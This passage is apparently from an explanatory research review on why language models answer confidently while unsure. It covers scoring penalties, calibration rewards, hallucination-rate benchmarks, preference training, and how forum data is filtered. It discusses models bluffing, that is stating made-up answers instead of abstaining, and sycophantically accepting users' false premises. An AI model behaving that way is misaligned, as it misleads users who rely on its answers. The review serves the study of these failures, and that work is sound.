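Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for "I don't know", and that credit was minimal. WildBench uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a made-up answer.

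The weakest step in the argument is the claim that benchmarks shape models' behaviour. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, architectures and training methods partly by their effect on benchmark scores, so models end up permanently in "exam mode". This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training matched models under different scoring rules. Reinforcement learning could encourage guessing more directly. If it rewards a right answer with one point and anything else with zero, training favours guessing over abstaining, because only a guess can earn the point.

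### A rule that makes abstaining worthwhile

The obvious remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. Answering then earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Call this threshold t. To make a model answer only when its confidence is above t, the test has to set the penalty at

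L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points. At 60%, its expected score is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% requires 9. Giving t points for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, leads to the same decisions.

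The right threshold depends on the situation. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. They propose "open rubrics", which state the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust its threshold.

To see whether this would change developers' incentives, they tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers a SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The safeguard reduced wrong answers, but it also reduced accuracy for every model. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42% and Grok 4's from 49% to 36%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the scoring rule stated in the question, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including no penalty. (When there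 was no penalty, the model used its second look to choose the better answer instead of abstaining.)

Stating the penalty helped even without the safeguard. When a wrong answer cost one point, GPT-5 averaged 0.18 points per question if it was told about the penalty and 0.05 if it wasn't. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. This suggests that the models guessed partly because they hadn't been told that wrong answers mattered, but also because they were overconfident. A change of scoring can help only if a model can tell, at least roughly, when it is likely to be wrong.

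### Training with different rewards

Some researchers have built this kind of scoring into reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model state its confidence, q, along with each answer, and reward it with

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and its value is then p². The model therefore gains by finding the answer most likely to be right and also by being honest about its chances. For example, a guess with a 20% chance earns 0.04 on average if the model says 20%, but −0.6 if it claims to be certain. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse, while theirs improved it without a loss of accuracy.

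This reward doesn't teach a model to abstain. A guess honestly reported at 20% confidence still earns slightly more than nothing, so the model keeps guessing and leaves the user to decide what to do with the answer. That is much better than a confident bluff, provided the user sees the model's stated confidence.

*TruthRL* (2025) instead scores abstention separately from error, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It reports that this cut hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning across four knowledge benchmarks. By the rule above, a one-point penalty corresponds to a threshold of 50%. If a model is 40% sure of each of its answers to 100 questions, this reward trains it to abstain on all of them, although guessing would produce about 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones. A user who can easily check the answers might prefer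 the guesses. Unlike an open rubric, the reward also sets one threshold for everybody during training.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private questions, which models answer in their own words without search or other tools. Of the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share that it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. The figures below for the GPT-6.2 models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the rest come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

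| Model | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |

These rates measure wrong guesses as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not as a share of all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the remaining 42%, which is about 5% of all questions. A model with a high rate can still answer more questions correctly than a model with a low one. At the benchmark's launch, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% but answered 16% correctly.

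The range from 4% to 59% is hard to explain by pretraining on web text alone, since all these developers presumably use a lot of it. Their corpora are private, so differences in data might account for part of the gap, but what developers do after pretraining probably matters more. The rate can also change quickly. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 10 percentage points more questions correctly than Argon but guessed slightly more often when it didn't know.

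The company's overall ranking now rewards abstention somewhat. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the score and avoiding hallucination for another 5%. With these weights, a model with Carbon's results gains from one more guess only if it is at least about 58% sure. This is the kind of incentive that Kalai and colleagues want. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's rise in the ranking partly to fewer hallucinations, but this doesn't establish that the ranking caused any developer to change its training.

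### Guessing a fact and guessing a meaning

The questions in AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA are clear and have definite answers. The theory explains less about why a model answers confidently when it is unsure about the request itself.

Scoring helps explain why a model would answer "Of which tribe was this chief?" instead of saying that the question is incomplete. A guess might earn the point, and pointing out the problem would earn nothing. But a penalty for wrong answers would not necessarily lead the model to ask for the missing information. Suppose a user writes "it stopped working after the update", and the model thinks there is a 50% chance that "it" is a phone. Its proposed fix has a 90% chance of working on a phone and no chance of working on anything else, so its overall chance of being right is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the model should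 answer only when it is more than 75% confident, so here it should hold back. "I don't know" and "which device?" then both earn 0, although only the question would help the user. To reward asking, the score has to include what happens after the user replies, as it does in some recent training methods. If the user says "phone", the model can answer with 90% confidence and expect 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points.

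The rule also depends on the model detecting the ambiguity. A model that never accounts for devices other than phones will estimate its chance of success at 90% and answer, because that exceeds the 75% threshold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining is deliberately simple, and say that adapting tests to the way meaning depends on context would be desirable.

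False premises are a different problem for the scoring view. Right-or-wrong grading doesn't obviously reward a model for endorsing the myth about swimming after a meal, which the model had already corrected, since the correction would presumably earn the point on a test of that myth. A defender of the scoring view could reply that most test questions have sound premises, and that models trained on such questions learn to take premises for granted. This might well be true, but it is a claim about what the tests contain and doesn't follow from the arithmetic of guessing.

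The singleton theorem may even count against a purely statistical explanation of why models don't ask. Kalai and colleagues contrast arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, with patterns such as grammar, spelling and politeness, which models learn with few errors because they recur throughout the training text. Asking which device someone has when their post doesn't name one looks much more like a pattern than an arbitrary fact. A model should be able to learn it from enough examples and apply it to devices it has never read about. If base models don't ask, a likely reason is that their training text contains too few examples of people asking, which is close to what the imitation view claims.

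## The view that assistant training creates the habit

According to the assistant-training view, a base model might ask "which device?" fairly often, but developers then train the question out of it. The example responses in SFT are complete answers. In preference optimization, a rater (a person or another language model) usually chooses between responses before the user has replied, when a clarifying question hasn't yet led to a better answer. If the rater compares "What device is it?" with the made-up advice to rebuild the index cache, only the advice offers a solution, and the rater can't easily fault it without knowing the device.

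Shaikh and colleagues argue in *Grounding Gaps* that non-expert raters want different things from an assistant, but can agree on qualities such as accuracy, relevance and clarity when they judge a single exchange. They say the resulting datasets favour responses that are immediately relevant to the request.

The preference for answers doesn't have to be strong. In the standard theory of preference optimization, the ideal trained model gives each response y a probability proportional to

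P(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here P(y) is the response's probability before this stage, r(y) is a score inferred from the raters' choices, and β sets how firmly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If raters choose an answer over a clarifying question 60% of the time, the answer's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.4055. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds of answering rise by a factor of exp(4.055), or about 58. A model that had learned from the invented forum thread to answer 70% of the time and ask 30% would then ask less than 1% of the time. If the raters had no preference, it would still ask 30% of the time. Real training doesn't match the formula exactly, but the formula shows how a mild preference could almost eliminate questions.

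### Models in the place of human helpers

To compare models with people, Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three datasets. In the first, crowdworkers who had done a short tutorial gave emotional support. In the second, teachers gave English lessons in a chatroom, and in the third, people tried to persuade a partner to donate to charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write a replacement. They gave it the conversation up to that point and an instruction, such as to role-play a therapist. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in both versions. The table gives the share of messages containing each act, with the human figure first.

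| Grounding act | Emotional support | English lessons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.0% / 11.6% | 8.2% / 1.7% |
| Acknowledgment | 12.9% / 1.1% | 16.6% / 5.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% |
| Clarifying question | 3.1% / 0.0% | 3.8% / 0.6% | 0.3% / 0.0% |

Shaikh and colleagues' main finding is that GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act. This figure averages the falls for follow-ups (64.3%), acknowledgments (83.4%) and clarifying questions in the lessons (84.8%). These gaps are very different. GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as the English teachers did, and leaving out an acknowledgment such as "I see" has little to do with answering confidently when confused. The gap in clarifying questions is more relevant, but people rarely asked these either, so the difference was only about three messages in a hundred.

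The researchers also checked whether models asked questions at the same points as people, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. On clarifying questions, GPT-3.5's average kappa with the original speakers was practically zero. When pairs of counsellors wrote the next message in the same emotional-support conversations, their kappa was 0.48, although this rests on only four clarifying questions.

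OpenAI does not publish how it trained GPT-3.5, so Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B. They used SFT on UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, then direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs from UltraFeedback that a language model had judged. They also tested an existing family of Llama 7B models at several stages of training. One of these had gone through PPO, a reinforcement learning method, instead of DPO. These are the results on the emotional-support conversations.

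| Writer | Follow-up | Acknowledgment | Clarifying | Kappa, clarifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.05% | 0.48 |
| Mistral, SFT | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.47% | 0.12 |
| Mistral, SFT and DPO | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.93% | 0.10 |
| Llama, base model | 15.6% | 15.3% | 3.01% | 0.14 |
| Llama, SFT | 15.2% | 16.7% | 2.24% | 0.14 |
| Llama, SFT and DPO | 11.2% | 16.1% | 2.11% | 0.05 |
| Llama, SFT and PPO | 12.1% | 14.1% | 2.58% | 0.07 |

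Shaikh and colleagues conclude that SFT does not improve grounding and that preference optimization "erodes" it. For Mistral, "erodes" refers to the model's agreement with people about when to use each act, which declined as DPO went on, and not to how often the model used them. Follow-up questions became rarer, but acknowledgments became more common. Clarifying questions went from about half a percent to about one percent, a difference of a few messages that is within the margin of error. Mistral already asked hardly any clarifying questions after SFT, so its results provide no evidence that preference optimization made them rarer.

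They don't show that SFT removed the questions either, because the comparison has no figure for Mistral before SFT. A rate of 0.47% after SFT could come from a base model that asked often or from one that almost never asked, and a supporter of the imitation view would expect the second.

The Llama results include a base model, which asked clarifying questions about as often as people did. The rate fell after SFT, fell slightly further after DPO, and partly recovered under PPO. This favours the assistant-training view, but the fall from 3.01% to 2.24% is only about eight messages in a thousand. The base model was also continuing a conversation in which a human supporter might already have asked several questions. Earlier questions would make a good text predictor more likely to produce another, and a single message such as "it stopped working after the update" contains none.

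The Llama experiment also doesn't completely separate assistant training from forums. One of the three feedback datasets used to train those models was Stanford Human Preferences, which treats the higher-scoring of two Reddit comments as the preferred response. If training on this dataset discouraged the models from asking questions, Reddit users' votes may be part of the reason.

The Mistral training data shows a preference against questions in general. The assistant asks a question in only 11.83% of the UltraChat samples. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of the preferred responses contain questions, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. These counts include offers such as "Would you like another example?" as well as clarifying questions.

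When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying questions where necessary, these rose from none to 1.16% of its messages, but its agreement with people about when to ask them was slightly worse than chance. The same instruction also mentioned follow-ups, and follow-up questions rose to 42%, far above the human rate. The model could evidently write questions, so a simple inability to do so does not explain why it rarely asked for clarification.

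### Real chat logs

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh and colleagues studied logs of people using assistants for their own purposes. The logs came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their messages and the assistants in 2% of theirs. Users followed up 15.6 times as often as the assistants did.

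However, the humans in that comparison are the users, whose job differs from the assistant's. The researchers also analysed MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person plays the assistant and helps with tasks such as booking a restaurant. These human assistants, too, asked for clarification in only 2% of their messages. On this measure, the assistant's role could explain the low rate even if training contributed nothing.

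The gap in follow-ups is harder to explain by role, because MultiWOZ users followed up only 1.7 times as often as the human assistants. When someone asks for a restaurant, a booking assistant may ask about price or area, and that question can count as a follow-up even though it obtains information the request left out. Shaikh and colleagues caution that differences between the tasks make direct comparisons difficult.

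The chat assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users corrected a misunderstanding in about 18% of their messages in the chat logs, compared with 3% in MultiWOZ. In WildChat, 12% of first messages corrected or reworded an earlier request. After one such message, the chance that the next would do the same was 30%.

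The researchers then built Rifts, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. They trained a model to predict from the opening message alone whether the user's next message would show a need for grounding, and kept the cases it predicted correctly with high confidence. Depending on the prediction, the assistant should ask a clarifying question, ask a follow-up, or just respond. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 23.23% on average, compared with 33% for random choice. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed, and about 2% of the time otherwise. About 24% of the test messages needed no question, so a model that never asked one would have scored about 24%.

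These results make the habit look nearly universal among those models, but they depend on how the benchmark defines when a model should ask for clarification. The messages that supposedly call for it include "What causes tailbone pain?", though many users would be happy with a list of common causes. The prediction model was also only modestly accurate overall, scoring 0.61 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1.

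Shaikh and colleagues concede in their discussion that models never trained to follow instructions already lean towards following them, probably because pretraining text contains so many instructional articles. If so, assistant training reinforces an existing tendency, which favours the rival views.

### Whether raters prefer confidence

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared how confidently models worded their answers at different stages of training. They gave several versions of GPT-3 multiple-choice questions, with many different instructions to explain their reasoning or say how certain they were. The base and SFT versions expressed doubt more often than certainty, but the version trained further on human preferences expressed certainty more often. The researchers saw the same reversal between Llama 2's base and chat models. This fits the assistant-training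 view well and is hard to reconcile with the idea that base models pick up an unwaveringly confident tone from the web.

To find out why, Zhou and colleagues examined a reward model, which is trained on raters' choices to score responses. The language model is then trained to produce responses that score higher. The reward model gave plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott" an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82, and expressions of doubt −1.86. The preference was much weaker in the data used to train the reward model, where expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so the raters preferred plain statements to emphatic ones.

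A plain statement still sounds confident. In another of their experiments, 25 people saw the start of an answer to a hard question about capital cities and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on answers beginning "I'm certain it's". A preference for plain answers can therefore produce a model that sounds sure even if no rater wanted false confidence. However, the comparison of chosen and rejected texts doesn't hold accuracy fixed, so some hedged answers may have lost because they were wrong. Raters who dislike hedging also don't necessarily dislike questions.

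### Whether raters prefer agreement

Raters might also encourage assistants to accept false premises. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked five assistants to analyse famous poems but named the wrong poet. All five could identify the real poets when asked. Yet when a user attributed John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, an assistant might discuss it as Plath's work without correcting the user.

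Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive the responses were. The researchers then fitted the model

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1, 0 or −1, depending on which response has more of the feature, and each α measures how much that feature matters. The function σ turns the sum into a probability. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of the crowdworkers' choices. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%, and the crowdworkers also favoured truthful responses. When Sharma and colleagues selected responses, or trained a model, to score well with the preference model used for Claude 2, some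 forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

Agreeing with users is often appropriate because many of them are right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge both how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable.

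The gap was often largest when the user's claim was valid. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weakens the simple account that annotators generally prefer agreement. They add that a model might still learn to associate agreement with reward from a dataset with many valid claims, and then agree with invalid ones too.

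Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and the instructions for these judges can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges told to emphasise values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with judges told to play those values down. The researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values shifted the results in both directions.

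### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

SFT might encourage confabulation even without biased raters. If the example responses contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining, it is trained to state things it has no basis for. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested this by varying the share of unfamiliar facts in the training questions. The model learned the unfamiliar facts slowly, and as it did, it gave more wrong answers to questions about other facts. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, and replacing the unfamiliar answers with "I don't know" also helped.

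*Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduced the effect, and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) isolated its cause more clearly. In the second paper, the model first reached 93% accuracy on facts it already knew that were not in the training questions. That accuracy then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned unfamiliar facts. It stayed stable when the researchers left the unfamiliar facts out, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

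This is good evidence that SFT can make a model less accurate, but not necessarily that SFT teaches it to bluff. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* attributes the decline to forgetting, in which new facts disrupt the memory of old ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also reports that models make overconfident wrong predictions about unfamiliar people as soon as they begin to acquire knowledge in pretraining, before SFT.

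*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises work by Kang and colleagues that fits the idea of a learned habit better. They found that when a fine-tuned model meets a question it can't answer, it imitates the responses given to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If those responses were confident, the model answers confidently too. Similarly, a model whose SFT examples pair vague requests with specific solutions could learn to offer a specific solution whenever a request is vague. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments used clear questions about facts.

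### Does post-training swamp pretraining?

Some researchers think that post-training is so powerful that habits from pretraining hardly matter. A well-known statement of this position is Evan Hubinger's comment, posted as "evhub", on *the void*, an essay by nostalgebraist (2025) about the character of AI assistants. Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, and he posts in a personal capacity. He was discussing whether writing about dangerous AI makes future models dangerous. He argued that such text affects a base model's starting tendencies, but that these "get massively swamped by post-training". The comment doesn't mention forum habits, but the argument would apply to them too.

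In Hubinger's toy model, a language model can adopt a good or a bad persona. Changing the pretraining text might shift the relative weight of the two by "a couple bits", or a factor of four in the odds, while post-training applies far more pressure. The 60–40 preference for answers in the earlier example multiplied the odds by about 58, or nearly six bits. If raters consistently preferred answers even by that modest margin, this preference could outweigh a sizeable difference in how often forum users ask questions.

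Others in the thread were less sure. Vivek Hebbar doubted that training combines influences as neatly as the toy model does, and called for research on how "sticky" early biases are. The pseudonymous commenter janus argued that post-training can transform the influence of earlier text but can't easily erase it.

Fine-tuning BlenderBot on crowdworker conversations removed most of the offensive language it had learned from Reddit, as Hubinger's argument would predict. But *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that some structure from early pretraining survives. A persona vector is a pattern in a model's internal activity associated with a trait such as humour, and adding it while the model writes strengthens that trait. Vectors taken from early in the pretraining of two open models, Olmo 3 and Apertus-8B, generally still worked after post-training. The finished models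 could therefore still express these traits when the vectors were added, but this doesn't show that they would express them otherwise.

To swamp what the model learned from forums, post-training must also reward or penalise the habit itself. A careful technician and a hasty guesser would give the same answer to "what is the capital of Mauritania?", so rewarding that answer doesn't favour either persona. They behave differently when a request is unclear. If post-training contains few unclear requests, or raters have no preference between asking and guessing, the balance the model learned from forums could survive even extensive post-training.

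## Whether forum threads contain clarifying questions, and whether models see them

The imitation view can be right only if clarifying questions are rare in forum text, since a model that imitated forum users accurately would ask about as often as they do. Researchers have collected millions of these questions from Stack Exchange and Reddit, mostly to train programs that ask them. But developers rearrange and filter forum threads before training models on them, which can remove the questions or separate them from the posts they were about.

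### How often forum users ask

Each Stack Exchange page has a question, its answers, and any comments on them. *An Inclusive Notion of Text* (2022) describes the comments on Stack Overflow, the network's programming site, as usually short and unstructured. When readers need more information to answer a question, they normally ask for it in a comment.

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, collected 77,097 examples from three of the network's computing sites. They looked for posts whose authors had later edited them or replied in the comments, and took the first comment on each post that contained a question. They then used the revision history to recover the post as it stood before the question. About 7% of the questions were really suggestions, such as "have you considered installing X?", so they wrote rules to remove these. When pairs of experts checked 500 examples,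 at least one expert judged the question valid in 88% of cases. The collection undercounts questions, since 35% to 40% of the posts had several and Rao and Daumé kept only the first. It also leaves out posts whose authors never responded and posts that drew no questions, so it can't show how often people ask clarifying questions.

Trienes and Balog (2019), in *Identifying Unclear Questions in Community Question Answering Websites*, come closer to giving a rate. They call a post unclear if another user's comment includes a sentence ending in a question mark and the poster then clarifies, and clear if it has an accepted answer and no comments or edits. Most posts fit neither definition, and they left these out. Of the remaining posts, 65% on Stack Overflow were unclear, as were 82% on Cross Validated, a statistics site. The 65% is about 3.8 million posts. *Contextual Documentation Referencing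 on Stack Overflow* (2019) gives the site's total as 19 million questions in December 2019, so about a fifth of all its questions were unclear in this sense.

Trienes and Balog acknowledge that their rule misses requests without a question mark ("Please post your code") and includes rhetorical questions ("Is this a real question?"). They also note that some answers to supposedly clear posts state an assumption where the writer could have asked a question, as in "Provided you are on system X, the solution is Y". Stating an assumption is another honest way to handle missing information, but a count of clarifying questions doesn't include it.

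In *Technical Q&A Site Answer Recommendation via Question Boosting*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2019) counted clarifying questions across whole sites, including unanswered posts. They split every comment on a question into sentences, kept those with a question mark, and discarded any longer than 20 words.

| Site | Questions posted | Comments on them | Clarifying questions found | Per 100 questions posted |
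|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Ubuntu | 315,924 | 188,920 | 72,359 | 23 |
| Super User | 380,940 | 237,668 | 96,296 | 25 |
| Stack Overflow (Python) | 1,236,748 | 766,490 | 329,768 | 27 |
| Stack Overflow (Java) | 1,581,814 | 1,032,176 | 467,772 | 30 |

The 766,490 comments on Python questions contained 329,768 extracted clarifying questions. A comment with three questions counts three times, so the share of comments that ask for clarification is below 43%. Gao and colleagues checked 100 of the extracted questions by hand and judged 91 to be genuine. The other nine were remarks such as "did you resolve this?" On Stack Overflow, about 12% of the questions came from the original posters themselves. Of the rest, only about a fifth came after somebody had already answered. Readers mostly asked before anyone committed to a solution, as Clark and Brennan's account of conversation would predict.

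Kumar and Black (2020), in *ClarQ*, used a classifier and found a higher figure across a wider range of subjects. They gathered 6,186,934 post-comment pairs from 173 Stack Exchange sites, all from posts that had received an answer. They had no large set of labelled examples, so they began by assuming that the last comment under a post was a clarifying question if it contained a question mark. They then repeatedly retrained the classifier on its own most confident predictions. It labelled 2,079,300 of the comments (34%) as clarifying questions.

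On a hand-labelled test covering sites such as cooking, photography and travel, 82% of the comments the classifier picked out were clarifying questions, but it found only 41% of the clarifying questions in the test. If its error rates were the same across all the data, the true number would be about twice the published total (0.82/0.41), or two-thirds of the comments. Kumar and Black wanted clean examples and didn't mind missing some, so the published total is a poor estimate of how often people ask clarifying questions.

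In the invented thread about the update, 30 of the 100 replies were questions. For a rough comparison, Stack Overflow had 28 million answers to 19 million questions, or about 147 answers per 100 questions, and Gao and colleagues found 27 clarifying questions per 100 Python posts there. If Python posts get a typical number of answers, clarifying questions make up about 15% of all answers and clarifying questions combined. This could be an underestimate, since Gao and colleagues' data has only 0.6 comments per Python question, whereas the whole site had about 1.5 comments per post. The average also includes many posts that needed no clarification, so the share on vague posts must be higher.

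Reddit has no separate place for comments on a question, so answers and clarifying questions appear together in the same thread. Stewart and Mihalcea (2021), in *How Well Do You Know Your Audience?*, searched about 6 million comments from five subreddits for advice on personal life, social disputes, law, computers and money. They had annotators label whether each question in a sample asked for more information, then trained a simple classifier on the labels to filter the rest. This left 730,620 questions under 270,694 posts.

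At most 12% of the comments therefore contained such a question, and fewer if some comments contained several. Nearly half of the questions came from one subreddit, AmItheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Some examples are plainly clarifying, such as "Where do you live?" under a post about changing careers. Others are closer to arguments, such as whether a sex offender shouldn't be kept away from children. The dataset excludes posts that drew no questions, so its average of 2.7 questions per post is a poor guide to how many a typical post draws.

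Even with generous allowance for these errors, forum users ask for clarification fairly often. In the chat logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied, assistants did so in only 2% of their messages. The comparison is loose, because forum posts differ from chat requests and one reader's question can serve everyone else in the thread. But it is a problem for the simplest form of the imitation view. Despite the selection effect, the people who replied asked enough questions that a model copying complete threads should ask more often than assistants do.

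### False premises and their corrections

Forum users also correct people. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) studied false premises in questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", the Reddit forum whose answers the Olmo 3 team used as examples of good text. Of 8,466 questions, 26% contained a false premise. For example, somebody asked how power plants store current, and the top reply began, "It's not being stored at all."

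The 26% figure depends on how Yu and colleagues identified false premises. They gave annotators each question with its most upvoted comment and asked whether the comment pointed out a false premise. Two annotators judged each question independently, and a third settled disagreements. This saved the annotators from researching every topic, but it means that every false premise they labeled comes with a correction. If the top comment went along with a mistake, the annotators would have marked the question as sound. The data therefore can't show what share of false premises commenters correct, and the real share of questions with false premises is probably higher.

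Repliers may miss many false assumptions. Yu and colleagues asked people to judge whether 186 questions contained one without seeing the Reddit comment, using web searches that excluded Reddit and Quora. They scored 70.9, compared with 85.1 for people who could see the comment and about 48 for random guessing. Many of their errors were disagreements, such as over whether the asker had made the assumption at all or whether it was important enough to correct. An ordinary reader who spends a minute on a reply might easily accept a premise that the top commenter would reject.

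Still, the top reply challenged the asker in about a quarter of these questions. In a sample of 50 challenges, 68% were easy to recognise from a cue such as "not", "actually" or "You are mistaken", usually in the first sentence. Training on these exchanges would give a model many examples of how to reject a premise.

A model that has seen how people reject a premise may still not know when to do so. Yu and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3 a question that assumed that an action and its equal and opposite reaction cancel out. None of its answers pointed out that the two forces don't cancel because they act on different objects. Several also got the physics wrong, so the model may have lacked the knowledge to object. This was a small trial of a 2022 model that had already been through post-training, so it is weak evidence for or against any of the three explanations.

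### Stack Exchange without the comments

Stack Exchange keeps clarifying questions in comments, separate from answers, so a developer who leaves comments out of the training data can lose nearly all of these questions. In December 2019, Stack Overflow had 72 million comments, more than its questions and answers combined.

The Pile, an 825-gigabyte open corpus from the research group EleutherAI, leaves out clarifying questions. According to the *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), its builders kept the text of each question and the top three answers with at least three upvotes, and discarded the other responses. The corpus therefore includes experts' answers to programming questions but not the questions they asked first, such as which version the poster is running.

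The effect of removing comments depends on how the poster answered the clarifying question. Rao and Daumé found that some posters edit the missing information into their post, while others supply it in another comment. If the poster edits the post to say that "it" is a phone, the corpus contains a clear question followed by a suitable answer, and the model learns nothing harmful. If the poster writes "a phone" in a comment instead, the corpus contains the original vague question followed directly by confident instructions for fixing a phone.

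Suppose this second case occurs in ten threads. Each time, somebody asks which device it is, the poster replies in a comment, and an answer follows. The Pile leaves out the comments, so all ten documents show a vague post and then a specific answer. The model learns from them to answer every time and to guess the device, because the information the repliers used is missing. Removing the comments turns careful exchanges into examples of answering confidently while confused. This is an inference from the format, and estimating how common such documents are would require counting how often posters reply without editing their posts.

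*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent corpus of openly licensed text that does keep the comments. Each document contains a question, the comments on it, its answers and the comments on those answers. The comments on the question come before the answers, so a request for information often comes directly after the post that prompted it. Training on these documents is therefore much closer to training on the site itself.

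If a corpus uses the latest version of an edited post, the post may already name the user's phone when a comment below it asks which device they have. A model could learn from such pages to ask for information it already has. Rao and Daumé avoided this problem by using the original post, and a developer who wanted to teach a model to ask good questions could do the same.

It is harder to tell whether other corpora include comments. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes RedPajama v1 as a reproduction of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model. Stack Exchange supplied 2% of that data, but the paper doesn't say whether RedPajama v1 keeps the comments. The companies behind the leading assistants publish even less about their training data, so it is not known whether models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 learned from complete Stack Exchange pages, from questions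 and answers without comments, or from both.

### Reddit threads in pieces

A Reddit thread is a tree, because the post and each comment can have several replies. A language model reads text in a single sequence, so developers have to decide how to flatten the tree.

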